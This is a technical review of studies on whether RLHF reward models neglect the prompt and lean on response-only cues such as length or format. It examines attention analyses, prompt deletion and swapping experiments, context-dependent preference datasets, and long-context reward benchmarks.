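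Computing gradients for a discriminative model takes little compute. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) obtains the reward's gradient at every position in a response from one backward pass, and uses these gradients to set how strongly each token is updated during reinforcement learning. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to divide the reward for a reasoning step among its tokens. It found that the size of a token's estimated influence worked better for this than a signed estimate, which suggests some caution about inferring the direction of an effect from a gradient. Both methods focus on the response, but the same kind of backward pass could also return gradients for the prompt, which would show how sensitive the score is to each part of the input.

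### Do attention weights show what a model uses?

Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before reward models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in recurrent text models often correlated poorly with gradient measures of importance. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the learned weights can be meaningful even if alternatives exist, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Their tests suggested that the learned weights captured something useful that the artificial alternatives did not.

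For reward models, the narrower claim is that a small attention share for the prompt shows that the prompt has little effect on the score. This inference can fail in several ways.

Attention weights leave out the size of what each token contributes. The first token's value vector, for example, is unusually small in the models that Gu and colleagues examined. If the value vectors of the start token and the separator were both a tenth of the normal length, their combined weight of 75% would count for as much as 7.5% on ordinary text, and the prompt's 15% would make up nearly half of the total contribution. Gu and colleagues did not measure the separator in a reward model, so the assumption about its length is a guess.

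The separator may also be more than a sink. No token precedes the start token, so its hidden state is the same for every input and carries no information about the prompt. The separator comes after the prompt and can attend to all of it, so its hidden state can summarize the prompt. If it does, attention to the separator is an indirect form of attention to the prompt. The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which scores several responses in one pass, relies on the same property when it uses each response's last token as a summary of that response. The mask makes such a summary possible but doesn't guarantee that the network forms one.

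Information about the prompt can also reach the readout token through the response tokens. In the curt reply, the hidden state of "shipped" can come to represent that the reply only repeats what the customer wrote. When the readout token attends to "shipped" in a later layer, this appears in an attention chart as attention to the response, even though the hidden state carries information about the prompt.

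The readout token could give the prompt no weight in any layer and still produce a score that depends on it, because response tokens can pass on information from the prompt. In a 32-layer network, the readout token can attend directly to the prompt in each of the 32 layers. There are also 496 pairs of layers in which a response token can take in information from the prompt in the earlier layer and pass it to the readout token in the later one. These counts do not measure how much information each route carries, but they do show how many routes a chart of the readout token's attention leaves out.

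An eye-tracking experiment provides some evidence that the prompt changes how reward models distribute attention within the response. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read and compared responses. They then compared how long people looked at each word with how much attention the word received in three reward models, excluding special tokens. The match was closer when the models processed the prompt together with the response than when they processed the response alone.

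This is expected if response tokens take in information from the prompt, but it could have other causes. Adding any text before the response shifts the position of every word in the response and could move an attention sink away from its first words. A control with unrelated prompts would help separate the effect of the prompt's content from the effect of its presence. The experiment also gives no sign that preference training makes attention more humanlike, since the base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched human gaze better than the reward model built on the same family.

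Nadaf warns more directly against judging importance from the readout token. Each layer's attention and feedforward components contribute to the readout token's hidden state, and a reward model's score is the sum of these contributions. Nadaf ranked 64 components by the size of their contributions. He then replaced each component's output with its output for the other response in the pair, reran the rest of the network and measured the change in score. If contributions at the readout token were a good guide to importance, ranking the components by change in score would give a similar order.

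The components that contributed most to the score were not generally the ones whose replacement changed it most. The rank correlation between contribution and replacement effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM, another reward model based on Llama. In one Skywork pair, the last feedforward component contributed most to the score, at 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first feedforward component changed the score by 30.3 points. In another pair, attention components in the middle layers had the largest effects. This fits the idea that much of the important processing happens before the result reaches the readout token.

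However, the experiment used only three pairs for each model, and it tested whole components rather than attention weights. The 30.3-point change is also almost five times the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in that category, which suggests that the replacement disrupted the network's processing. The change may therefore overstate how much the early layers matter to the preference itself.

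A better test would block the routes one at a time. If scores stayed the same when the readout token couldn't attend to the prompt, but changed when the response tokens couldn't, then the prompt would be affecting the score mainly through the response tokens. The route through the separator would need a separate test. Deleting or rewriting the prompt, which Dou and colleagues also tried, affects every route at once, so a score that barely changes afterward is much stronger evidence of prompt neglect than a small attention share.

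## Does the reward change when the prompt changes?

Reward models respond to changes in the prompt, though often less than they should. Researchers can test this without measuring attention by keeping the response fixed, changing or deleting the prompt, and comparing the scores. The result is informative only if the change should affect the score. It may not for pairs like the two replies about order #123, where tone alone is enough to rank them.

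### Deleting the prompt from the front

Dou and colleagues deleted a growing share of each HH-RLHF prompt, starting from the first token, and measured how often their reward model still preferred the chosen response.

| Share of prompt deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model kept 84% of its advantage over chance after losing 90% of the prompt. Dou and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut and often relied mainly on the response. But the end of the prompt still mattered. Deleting the first 90% lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and deleting the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6.

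Deleting from the front of a prompt removes the user's last question last. For example, a 126-word conversation about buying a laptop, which Dou and colleagues wrote for another test, ends with "Can you recommend a few laptops suitable for everyday office work?" Deleting the first 90% leaves that question whole, while deleting 97% leaves only about four words, "for everyday office work". A person who saw only the last question could still tell that a list of gaming laptops was a poor answer.

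A sound model might therefore lose little accuracy at 90%, especially since the relevant text in HH-RLHF tends to be near the end of the prompt. Dou and colleagues did not ask people to judge the shortened conversations, and they did not report accuracy for the response alone. Their results fit either a model that neglects earlier turns or a sound model tested on data where those turns seldom matter.

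Zang masked the prompt and response as one sequence, in ten equal stages from the front. Accuracy was stable in the early stages and dropped sharply after 80% of the sequence was masked, which he attributes to attention that favours later tokens. But the late stages mask the response, and no model can rank responses it has not received. For example, if the prompt is four times as long as the response, it fills the first 80% of the sequence, so the drop begins when the masking reaches the response.

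The percentages in the two studies are therefore not comparable. Deleting 97% of a prompt removes less than 80% of the whole sequence unless the prompt is almost five times as long as the response. For shorter prompts, Dou and colleagues' model had lost ten points by a stage where Zang's was still fairly stable. This may not be a real conflict, because the studies used separately trained models and Zang's average mixes sequences with different proportions of prompt and response.

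Masking the joint sequence also treats the two responses in a pair differently if their lengths differ. For example, with a 300-token prompt and responses of 100 and 50 tokens, masking 80% removes the entire prompt from the first sequence but leaves the last 20 prompt tokens in the second. The model then scores the responses under different prompts, and any part of the score that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels out.

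### Rewriting the prompt

Dou and colleagues also rewrote prompts by hand so that a response no longer suited them. In one conversation, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet. The response, which scored 3.06, recommends preparing meals in advance, trying new recipes, eating a variety of whole foods and consulting a nutritionist. In the rewritten version, the user is changing diet for ethical and environmental reasons and ends by asking for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same response no longer answers the question, but the reward model still scored it 2.91.

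The two scores come from different prompts, so this apparent prompt neglect may not be real. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward scores compare across prompts, points out that the part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss but not in a comparison between prompts. If that part is $c(x)$ for the original prompt and $c(x')$ for the rewritten one, the difference between the two scores includes $c(x) - c(x')$, which training leaves undetermined.

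Suppose a response about cutting waste had scored 1.0 under the original diet prompt and 4.0 under the rewritten one. The meal-planning response would have gone from scoring 2.06 higher than that response to scoring 1.09 lower. The ranking would have changed correctly, even though the meal-planning response's own score hardly moved. Dou and colleagues scored only one response in each case, so we can't rule this out from their example. The same limitation applies to the larger drop they report for AttnRM, from 2.89 to 1.57.

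In Dou and colleagues' second case, the user says early on that they need a laptop mainly for work and browsing the web, and the response to the final question recommends three gaming laptops. The response scored 1.52. The rewritten final question asks for "a few more laptops" and no longer mentions office work, and the score rose to 2.36. Dou and colleagues call this unreasonable. However, their caption describes a request for lightweight laptops and a response without gaming laptops, neither of which matches the conversation.

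Gaming laptops do suit the new question better than the old one, so a sound model might also raise the score. If the two scores are comparable at all, the increase suggests that the model responded to the last question and gave too little weight to what the user said earlier. That would agree with the deletion experiment.

Two conversations written to illustrate a problem can't show how common it is. The comparison also needs a control in which the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If a paraphrase moved the score by 0.5, a drop of 0.15 would mean little. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski include three paraphrases of each prompt in their test protocol, along with unrelated prompts, similar prompts and prompts of matching length.

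### Pairs whose ranking depends on the prompt

A better test compares two responses under the same prompt and uses pairs that nobody could rank without seeing the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a dataset, called RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"). Each item has a request, two responses and two alternative contexts. The better response depends on which context the model receives.

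In one item, the user requests a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, and the other economics. The first is better if the user is writing for a nutrition class, and the second if they are preparing for a business competition.

GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset in several steps:

1. Pitis and colleagues selected 42,000 requests that had no single correct answer.
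2. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two specific criteria and a good response to suit each. The instructions ruled out direct opposites, such as brevity and detail.
3. A second prompt told it to check each item critically and reject those that failed the requirements.
4. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario to match each criterion, such as the nutrition class, and another round of checks removed weak items.

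The test set contains 1,000 paired items. In small validation samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time when they saw the criteria and 95% of the time when they saw the scenarios.

A model that ignores the context ranks the responses the same way both times, so it gets one ranking right and the other wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, no matter how well it recognises good writing in general.

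Dou and colleagues tested their HH-RLHF reward model on the scenarios. It switched its preference correctly in 19% of cases and failed to switch in the other 81%. A model that ranked each pair at random would be right under both scenarios 25% of the time. This result is much stronger evidence of prompt neglect than the deletion experiment, because people can do the task and the response alone doesn't reveal the answer.

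Other reward models did much better, as Pitis and colleagues had already found. The table also includes their results on Preference Bench, a dataset where the better response is usually clear without the added criterion.

| Reward model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
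| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

If UltraRM's 77.3% applies equally to both scenarios of each item, it must have ranked both correctly for at least 55% of the items. That is almost three times the 19% from Dou and colleagues, so their 81% failure rate describes one model rather than reward models in general. Part of the difference could come from the wording of the input. Pitis and colleagues explicitly told Mistral RM to consider the criteria or context, whereas Dou and colleagues do not describe how they presented the scenarios.

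The scenario can affect a reward model's scores even when the preferred response doesn't switch. If the first response led by 2.0 points in one scenario and by 0.2 in the other, the gap would have shrunk by 1.8 points in the right direction, but the model would still have failed to switch. Reporting the change in the gap would distinguish a change too small to switch the preference from no change at all.

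Mistral CARM is Mistral RM trained further on about 34,000 examples, most of them related to changing contexts. Its accuracy on the scenarios rose by 21 points with the same architecture, so the causal mask and the single readout token do not prevent a reward model from using this kind of information, at least in short prompts.

The measured effect of adding a criterion depends on the dataset. It raised UltraRM's accuracy by 35 points on RPR but by only 2 on Preference Bench, so a researcher who used only Preference Bench could wrongly conclude that the model ignores criteria. The deletion experiment on HH-RLHF has the same weakness.

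Pitis and colleagues also found cases in which models seemed to disregard direct instructions. They added a statement that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On votes from Chatbot Arena, UltraRM still agreed with the original human choice 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the statement. On Preference Bench, the same statement reduced agreement from 88.8% to 46.7%, so the model did not always ignore it. This is an unusual test of whether a model responds to the prompt, because ordinary preference data contain few requests to reward bad answers.

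An earlier dataset, from *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used pairs of similar prompts instead of added context. In one pair, the first prompt asks about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks about additive models. The right response is "cyan, magenta, and yellow" for the first and "red, green, and blue" for the second. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B chose the matching response 53.6% of the time on average across four tasks. Three of the researchers, judging 100 examples by majority vote, scored 82.8%.

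Each response is good for its own prompt, so general quality does little to distinguish them, and a model that neglected the prompt would score near 50%. A result near 50% could also reflect limited ability, since the model was a small one from 2023 and the tasks included translating German and summarising news articles. In a second test, Shen and colleagues kept the response and swapped the prompt, and accuracy was 49.4%. This result is harder to interpret because the test compares scores across prompts, and each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset.

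### Deleting or swapping a maths question

Mathematics offers a test with objectively correct answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that judge solutions to math problems. Such models usually learn from solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from preference pairs. Their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so comparing them across prompts makes more sense than comparing Bradley-Terry scores.

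Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each question and measured how altering the input changed the scores. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution. Replacing the question with a different one had a moderate effect. Replacing the numbers in the question with random values had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They conclude that the models assess a solution's consistency instead of understanding the problem.

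But a good grader's scores would also change a lot when the numbers in a problem change, because a correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. The moderate effect of replacing the whole question is harder to explain. The solution is then just as wrong, so the scores should have changed at least as much. The models may have partly ignored questions unrelated to the solution.

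Xu and colleagues then used the scores for best-of-N selection. Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight solutions to each question, and a reward model selected one. An outcome reward model judges the solution as a whole, while a process reward model judges each step. For process reward models, they used the score of the last step. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four maths benchmarks.

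| Question given to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Correct question | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

When the question was removed, selection kept 71% of its benefit with the outcome model and 77% with the process model. The benefit disappeared when the question was replaced with the wrong one. A model that ignored the question would have selected equally well in all three conditions, so these results are evidence that neither model ignores the prompt completely.

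These results are also roughly what a good grader would produce. Without the question, the grader could still find arithmetic errors, and a written solution often repeats the numbers from the question. Given the wrong question, the grader would judge nearly all eight solutions incorrect and have little basis for choosing between them. Deleting the prompt is therefore a weak test of whether a reward model uses it when the response contains much of the same information.

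The evidence is less clear when a stronger model writes the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 64.4% without selection. Choosing from 16 solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 66.5% with the correct question, 66.1% with no question and 65.4% with the wrong one. About half of the gain remained with the wrong question, which could indicate that the reward model partly neglects the question, but the whole gain was only about two points. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the wrong question reduced the average from 67.4% to 64.7%, removing almost all of the gain.

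### Replacing the prompt in current reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested newer reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the responses again.

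Scores for responses to the same original prompt stayed clustered. This is possible because such responses often share a subject and a format, which the model can detect without the prompt. But the average score for each prompt no longer followed the human ratings. The correlation between the two fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15.

So these models' scores depend on the prompt, and they agree better with human ratings when the original prompts are used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that a fixed instruction may be an unfamiliar input. The correlation could also come partly from the prompt alone. If some requests are harder and usually receive worse answers, a model could give lower scores to all responses to them, regardless of how well each response fits the request. RLHF mainly needs the model to rank responses to the same prompt,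 and a model could pass this test while failing to switch its preference on RPR.

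## Why does preference training let a model neglect the prompt?

A reward model can lower its training loss substantially without using the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and features of the responses alone, such as their length, often predict which one people preferred. In HH-RLHF, the relevant part of the prompt also tends to come near the end, so models may learn to overlook earlier text.

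### A score in three parts

Any reward can be split into a part that depends on the prompt, a part that depends on the response, and a part that depends on how well the two fit together:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The split is unique if $a(x)$ is the prompt's average score over many responses, $b(y)$ is the response's average score over many prompts minus the overall average, and $c(x,y)$ is the remainder. For the complaint about order #123, $b(y)$ might reflect that one reply is polite and the other curt, while $c(x,y)$ might reflect that the curt reply only repeats what the customer wrote.

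The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between the two scores, in which $a(x)$ cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[b(y_w) - b(y_l)\big] + \big[c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big]$$

Suppose the apologetic reply's score of 2.0 consists of 0.5 from $a$, 1.2 from $b$ and 0.3 from $c$, and the curt reply's score of 1.0 consists of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The scores differ by 1.0, with 0.8 of the difference coming from $b$ and only 0.2 from $c$. A model without $c$ would still give the apologetic reply a preference probability of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the full model.

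Prompt neglect comes from $b(y)$, which remains after the subtraction and does not depend on the prompt. Losing $a(x)$ does not by itself harm the ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly without this term and 75.3% with it. The models without it were worse at picking the best 30% of responses from many prompts, which requires scores to be comparable across prompts.

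### How much the loss rewards using the prompt

Suppose response-only cues predict 68% of the labels, and a model that also uses the prompt predicts 72%. Using the prompt therefore adds only four of the 22 points above chance. The prompt accounts for a somewhat larger share of the reduction in loss. If a model gave every pair the same well-calibrated confidence, its loss would be 0.693 at chance, 0.627 with response-only cues and 0.593 with the prompt as well, so about a third of the reduction would depend on the prompt.

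The training signal for using the prompt is also noisy. The cues misrank 320 of 1,000 pairs. If the fuller model still ranks correctly every pair that the cues get right, using the prompt corrects 40 of the 320. The other 280 stay wrong, many perhaps because their labels are noisy. All 320 pairs can produce large gradients, but only the 40, or one in eight, train the model to use the prompt better.

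Meanwhile, the pairs that the cues rank correctly contribute less and less. Once $b$ alone produces a gap of 2, the factor in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair does little to strengthen $c$, even if the prompt also favours the chosen response.

The 68% figure is an assumption. When Dou and colleagues deleted nearly all of the prompt, their reward model's accuracy fell by about ten points, so the prompt could add that much or more on HH-RLHF. But that model had been trained with prompts, and one trained on responses alone might predict the labels better than it did without them. Training such a model would be the most direct way to measure how much the prompt helps predict a dataset's labels.

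### What the pairs leave out

Part of $c(x,y)$ can cancel too, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and two on-topic responses get about the same credit for being on topic. In *RRM*, a Google DeepMind study, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that standard training never combines a pair of responses with a prompt from another example. A reward model can therefore learn from what they call artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, while ignoring the prompt. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

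Liu and colleagues also prove that preference data cannot always show whether an artifact, such as length, influenced the labels. Their proof assumes that the artifact is perfectly correlated with how well the response fits the prompt. A model that relies on length then makes the same predictions as one that relies on fit or on any mixture of the two. With a weaker correlation, enough data could distinguish these models, but mainly through the pairs in which length and fit disagree.

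The same gap in the data affects formats. Wang, Shi and colleagues note in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a prompt requests a particular format, the collected responses usually share it. If both responses are poems, any bonus for poems is added to both scores and cancels, so training doesn't determine its size. Unlike a bonus for length, this one doesn't help the model predict labels. It matters later, when the policy writes in a format that the prompt didn't request.

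In one of their examples, the prompt was for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A reward model built on Llama-2-7B scored a technical article at −3.01, only slightly above an actual advertisement at −3.15 but far above a poem at −8.50. When the prompt was for a journal entry about the night sky, the same model ranked the technical article last of five. The format bonus evidently doesn't override every prompt, and these examples are too few to show how often it does.

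### Length as a substitute for the prompt

Length is the response-only cue with the most evidence behind it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models based on Llama-7B with a rule that always picks the longer response. The table also gives the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Picking the longer response | Trained reward model | Correlation with length |
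|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogues) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The rule achieves between 44% and 50% of the reward models' advantage over chance. This doesn't show that the models used length instead of the prompt, because longer answers may also be better. But when Singhal and colleagues removed the length imbalance from the WebGPT training data, accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little from the remaining pairs, though it also had less data to learn from. On Stack, the balanced model still reached 61.9% with almost no correlation between score and length, so it had learned other useful features.

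The models scored the two responses almost equally in most training pairs, and when they confidently preferred the wrong response, it was overwhelmingly the longer one. Something other than length had determined the labels in those pairs, and the models failed to detect it. Adding pairs whose rejected response came from another prompt reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. This is what one would expect if ordinary pairs do too little to train models to use the prompt.

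Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model in PPO with a formula that used only the response's length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For a policy trained with the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. A reward that never used the prompt was therefore about as effective as a learned one by this measure.

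However, the annotators were language models that may favour long answers. The length-only policy could also still respond to the prompt, because PPO penalised it for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, its figure fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

Length bias also appears in models from 2024. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on part of HH-RLHF and tested them separately on pairs where the chosen response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. The model based on Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.7% of the time when the chosen response was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did worse than guessing when people preferred the shorter response.

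Overall accuracy hides this bias because the chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. After Zhao and colleagues corrected the Qwen model for length, its accuracy was 73.6% on pairs with a longer chosen response and 65.7% on pairs with a shorter one. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer the corrected model.

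Correcting for length doesn't necessarily make a model use the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that most earlier methods penalise cues such as length without encouraging the model to base its preferences on the prompt's intent. In the notation above, removing one cue from $b(y)$ doesn't add anything to $c(x,y)$, and the model may rely on another cue instead, such as an agreeable tone. A preference for length also isn't always a sign of prompt neglect, because some prompts call for a long answer.

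### Relevant text near the end of the prompt

A reward model can also use the prompt but learn to favour its most recent part. To find where the relevant text lies in HH-RLHF, Dou and colleagues divided prompts of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments. GPT-4o judged whether each segment was relevant to rating the two responses, given the full prompt and both responses. Relevant segments appeared throughout the prompts but were more common towards the end. This is natural in a conversation, where the last message usually contains the request.

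Training adjusts queries and keys so that tokens which help to rank the pair get more attention. Suppose the text that decides the ranking is in the last tenth of the prompt in 70% of pairs, and in each earlier tenth in only about 3%. A head that favours recent positions will find the deciding text most of the time. A head that searches by content could find it in the other pairs too, but this is harder to learn because what counts as relevant changes from one conversation to the next.

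A head that favours recent text could miss a deciding fact that comes early, as in the laptop conversation, and still do well on most of HH-RLHF.

Dou and colleagues suggest this only as a possible cause, and their evidence is about the data rather than what the model learned from it. They checked GPT-4o's labels on a small sample but give no accuracy figure. Language models may also favour recent text before preference training begins. One could test the explanation by training two reward models on the same synthetic conversations, with the deciding facts placed early for one and late for the other. If only the second model favoured recent text, the position of relevant text in the training data would be the likely cause. Dou and colleagues consider balancing a real dataset this way expensive and often impractical.

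### How to tell the shortcut from dilution

Reward models can rely on learned shortcuts even on short inputs, where dilution is a poor explanation. The HH-RLHF model usually failed to switch its preference on RPR, even though the prompts contained only a request and a brief scenario. Responses in RLCD average just 45 tokens, but the reward model's scores still followed length closely.

A longer context window doesn't remove the shortcut either, because it lets the model accept more tokens without changing the training loss. Sharper attention can help a head concentrate on a relevant token, but the model must still learn which tokens are relevant.

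On long inputs, dilution and learned neglect of the prompt can produce the same errors. If dilution weakens the information from the prompt, $c(x,y)$ shrinks and $b(y)$ decides the ranking, so even a model that had learned to use the prompt would favour the longer response. To separate the causes, researchers need to test pairs whose ranking depends on the prompt, with each pair presented at several lengths.

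| Test | Expected with a learned shortcut | Expected with dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Accuracy near chance | High accuracy |
| Same prompts with irrelevant text added | Little further change | Accuracy falls as length grows |
| Further training on short, prompt-dependent pairs | Accuracy on short prompts rises | The fall with length remains |
| Logits scaled up on long inputs | Little change | Accuracy partly recovers |

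The design of *RMGAP* (2026) would suit the short prompts. It starts with four responses to one request, each in a different style. A language model then writes a new prompt to suit each response, without naming the style. A reward model that used only $b(y)$ would pick the same response under all four prompts, so it would be right 25% of the time.

Mistral RM improved greatly on RPR after further training, which suggests that its problem with short prompts was learned. But RPR doesn't measure how the improved model would handle thousands of added tokens.

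A fall in accuracy with length wouldn't prove dilution on its own, because adding text also changes token positions and can introduce distractors. A model may also suffer from dilution and have learned to neglect the prompt. If it ranked 75% of the short pairs correctly and 55% after researchers added 8,000 irrelevant tokens, the added text would explain the 20-point fall but not the 25% of pairs that the model had already ranked wrongly.

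## How do reward models perform on inputs of thousands of tokens?

Many reward models judge less accurately as prompts grow from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, but some stay about as accurate and a few improve. The lowest scores come mostly from generative models that fail to return a usable verdict or cannot accept such long inputs. Dilution may explain part of the remaining decline, but the benchmarks change the task along with the length, so they cannot isolate the effect of dilution.

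### The design of Long-RewardBench

In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues introduced Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 items with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each item has a question, a long context such as a document or a code file, and two to four responses. They took the questions and contexts from existing datasets, had several language models write responses, and ranked the responses with automatic metrics. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

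A thousand of the items are pairs. They cover summaries, learning from examples in the prompt, safety, citations, code, maths and questions about documents. The other 900 items require ranking two, three or four responses.

In half of the pairs, different models wrote the two responses. In the other half, one model wrote both, but Tang and colleagues altered its prompt to lower the quality of the rejected response. For example, they cut 4K to 32K tokens of context or added 4K to 8K tokens of distracting text. For some questions about documents, they removed the documents that contained the evidence.

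Suppose a long contract states the notice period in a late clause, and the rejected response was generated from a copy without that clause. If that response gives the wrong period as fluently as the other gives the correct one, a reward model can detect the error only by checking the contract. But if it says that the contract mentions no notice period, a reward model could reject it as unhelpful without seeing the contract. Tang and colleagues do not report how many pairs a model could rank from the responses alone.

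### Results from 4K to 128K

The table gives the percentage of pairs that eight generative models ranked correctly, before any of the training that Tang and colleagues propose.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Selene-Mini (8B) | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
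| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Hermes-3 (70B) | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Con-J (7B) | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2 (27B) | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these percentages are consistent with test sets of 295 pairs at 4K and only 115 at 128K. With 115 pairs, a model that guessed could score nine points above or below 50%.

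Of the 12 untrained generative models that Tang and colleagues tested by length, nine scored above 50% at 4K tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 74.9%. These scores in the table contradict their statement that all models fall below 50% at 4K, which comes from a separate analysis of four models on two tasks: questions about a single document and a synthetic reasoning task.

In that analysis, the 70B Skywork-Critic was right almost every time on document questions under 1K tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128K. Tang and colleagues say they used 150 items at each length, but the benchmark lists only three synthetic items at 128K, so they must have repeated these or added others. The claim may hold for the two tasks, but it doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole.

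### Scores far below 50%

Con-J scored 0.8% at 128K tokens, probably one correct verdict out of 115, while guessing would give 50%. If Con-J had consistently chosen the wrong response in the other 114 cases, reversing its choices would produce an almost perfect judge. More likely, it rarely returned a valid verdict.

When Tang and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found that generative models given long inputs often failed to follow the required answer format or gave judgments with no basis in the context. Some wrote an explanation that supported one response and then chose the other. Tang and colleagues also attribute scores below chance to format problems.

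If invalid answers count as wrong, the reported accuracy is the share of valid answers multiplied by the accuracy among them. Hermes-3 scored 61.4% at 4K tokens and 9.6% at 128K. At 128K, it could have given valid answers only 16% of the time and been as accurate in those as before, or given valid answers 19% of the time and been guessing. Without the rate of invalid answers, the score does not show whether its judgment became worse.

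Skywork-Critic's score depended heavily on the task format. The 8-billion-parameter version chose the better response in 55.3% of pairs but scored 0% when it had to rank two responses. The items were different, but both tasks compare two responses, so guessing would score 50% on either.

In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long responses, Skywork-Critic scored 25.1% when choosing the best of four responses. This is about what guessing would score, but 68.8% of the model's answers were invalid. If all the invalid answers counted as wrong, about 80% of its valid answers were right, although these may have been the easier cases. Huang and colleagues attribute the invalid answers to training that fitted such models too closely to choosing between two responses.

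Gemma-2 probably scores zero from 16K onwards because the inputs exceed its context window (the longest input a model accepts), which was 8,192 tokens when Gemma 2 was released. OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, shows the same pattern, scoring 41.4% at 4K, 14.1% at 8K and 0% from 16K. The original Llama 3 models also had an 8,192-token window. Even an item in the 8K group can exceed this limit once it includes the responses and instructions. Tang and colleagues do not state either model's window, but zeros at every longer length fit a hard limit much better than a gradual loss of attention.

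Con-J's score had already fallen to 27.4% at 16K tokens, which is within its 32K context window, so the window limit cannot be the cause. After further training that also taught it the output format, Con-J scored 63.5% at 128K, which suggests that much of its original failure came from invalid answers.

### Why some scores rise with length

Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 20 points higher at 128K tokens than at 4K. Attention dilution would lower scores, but other differences between short and long items could hide its effect.

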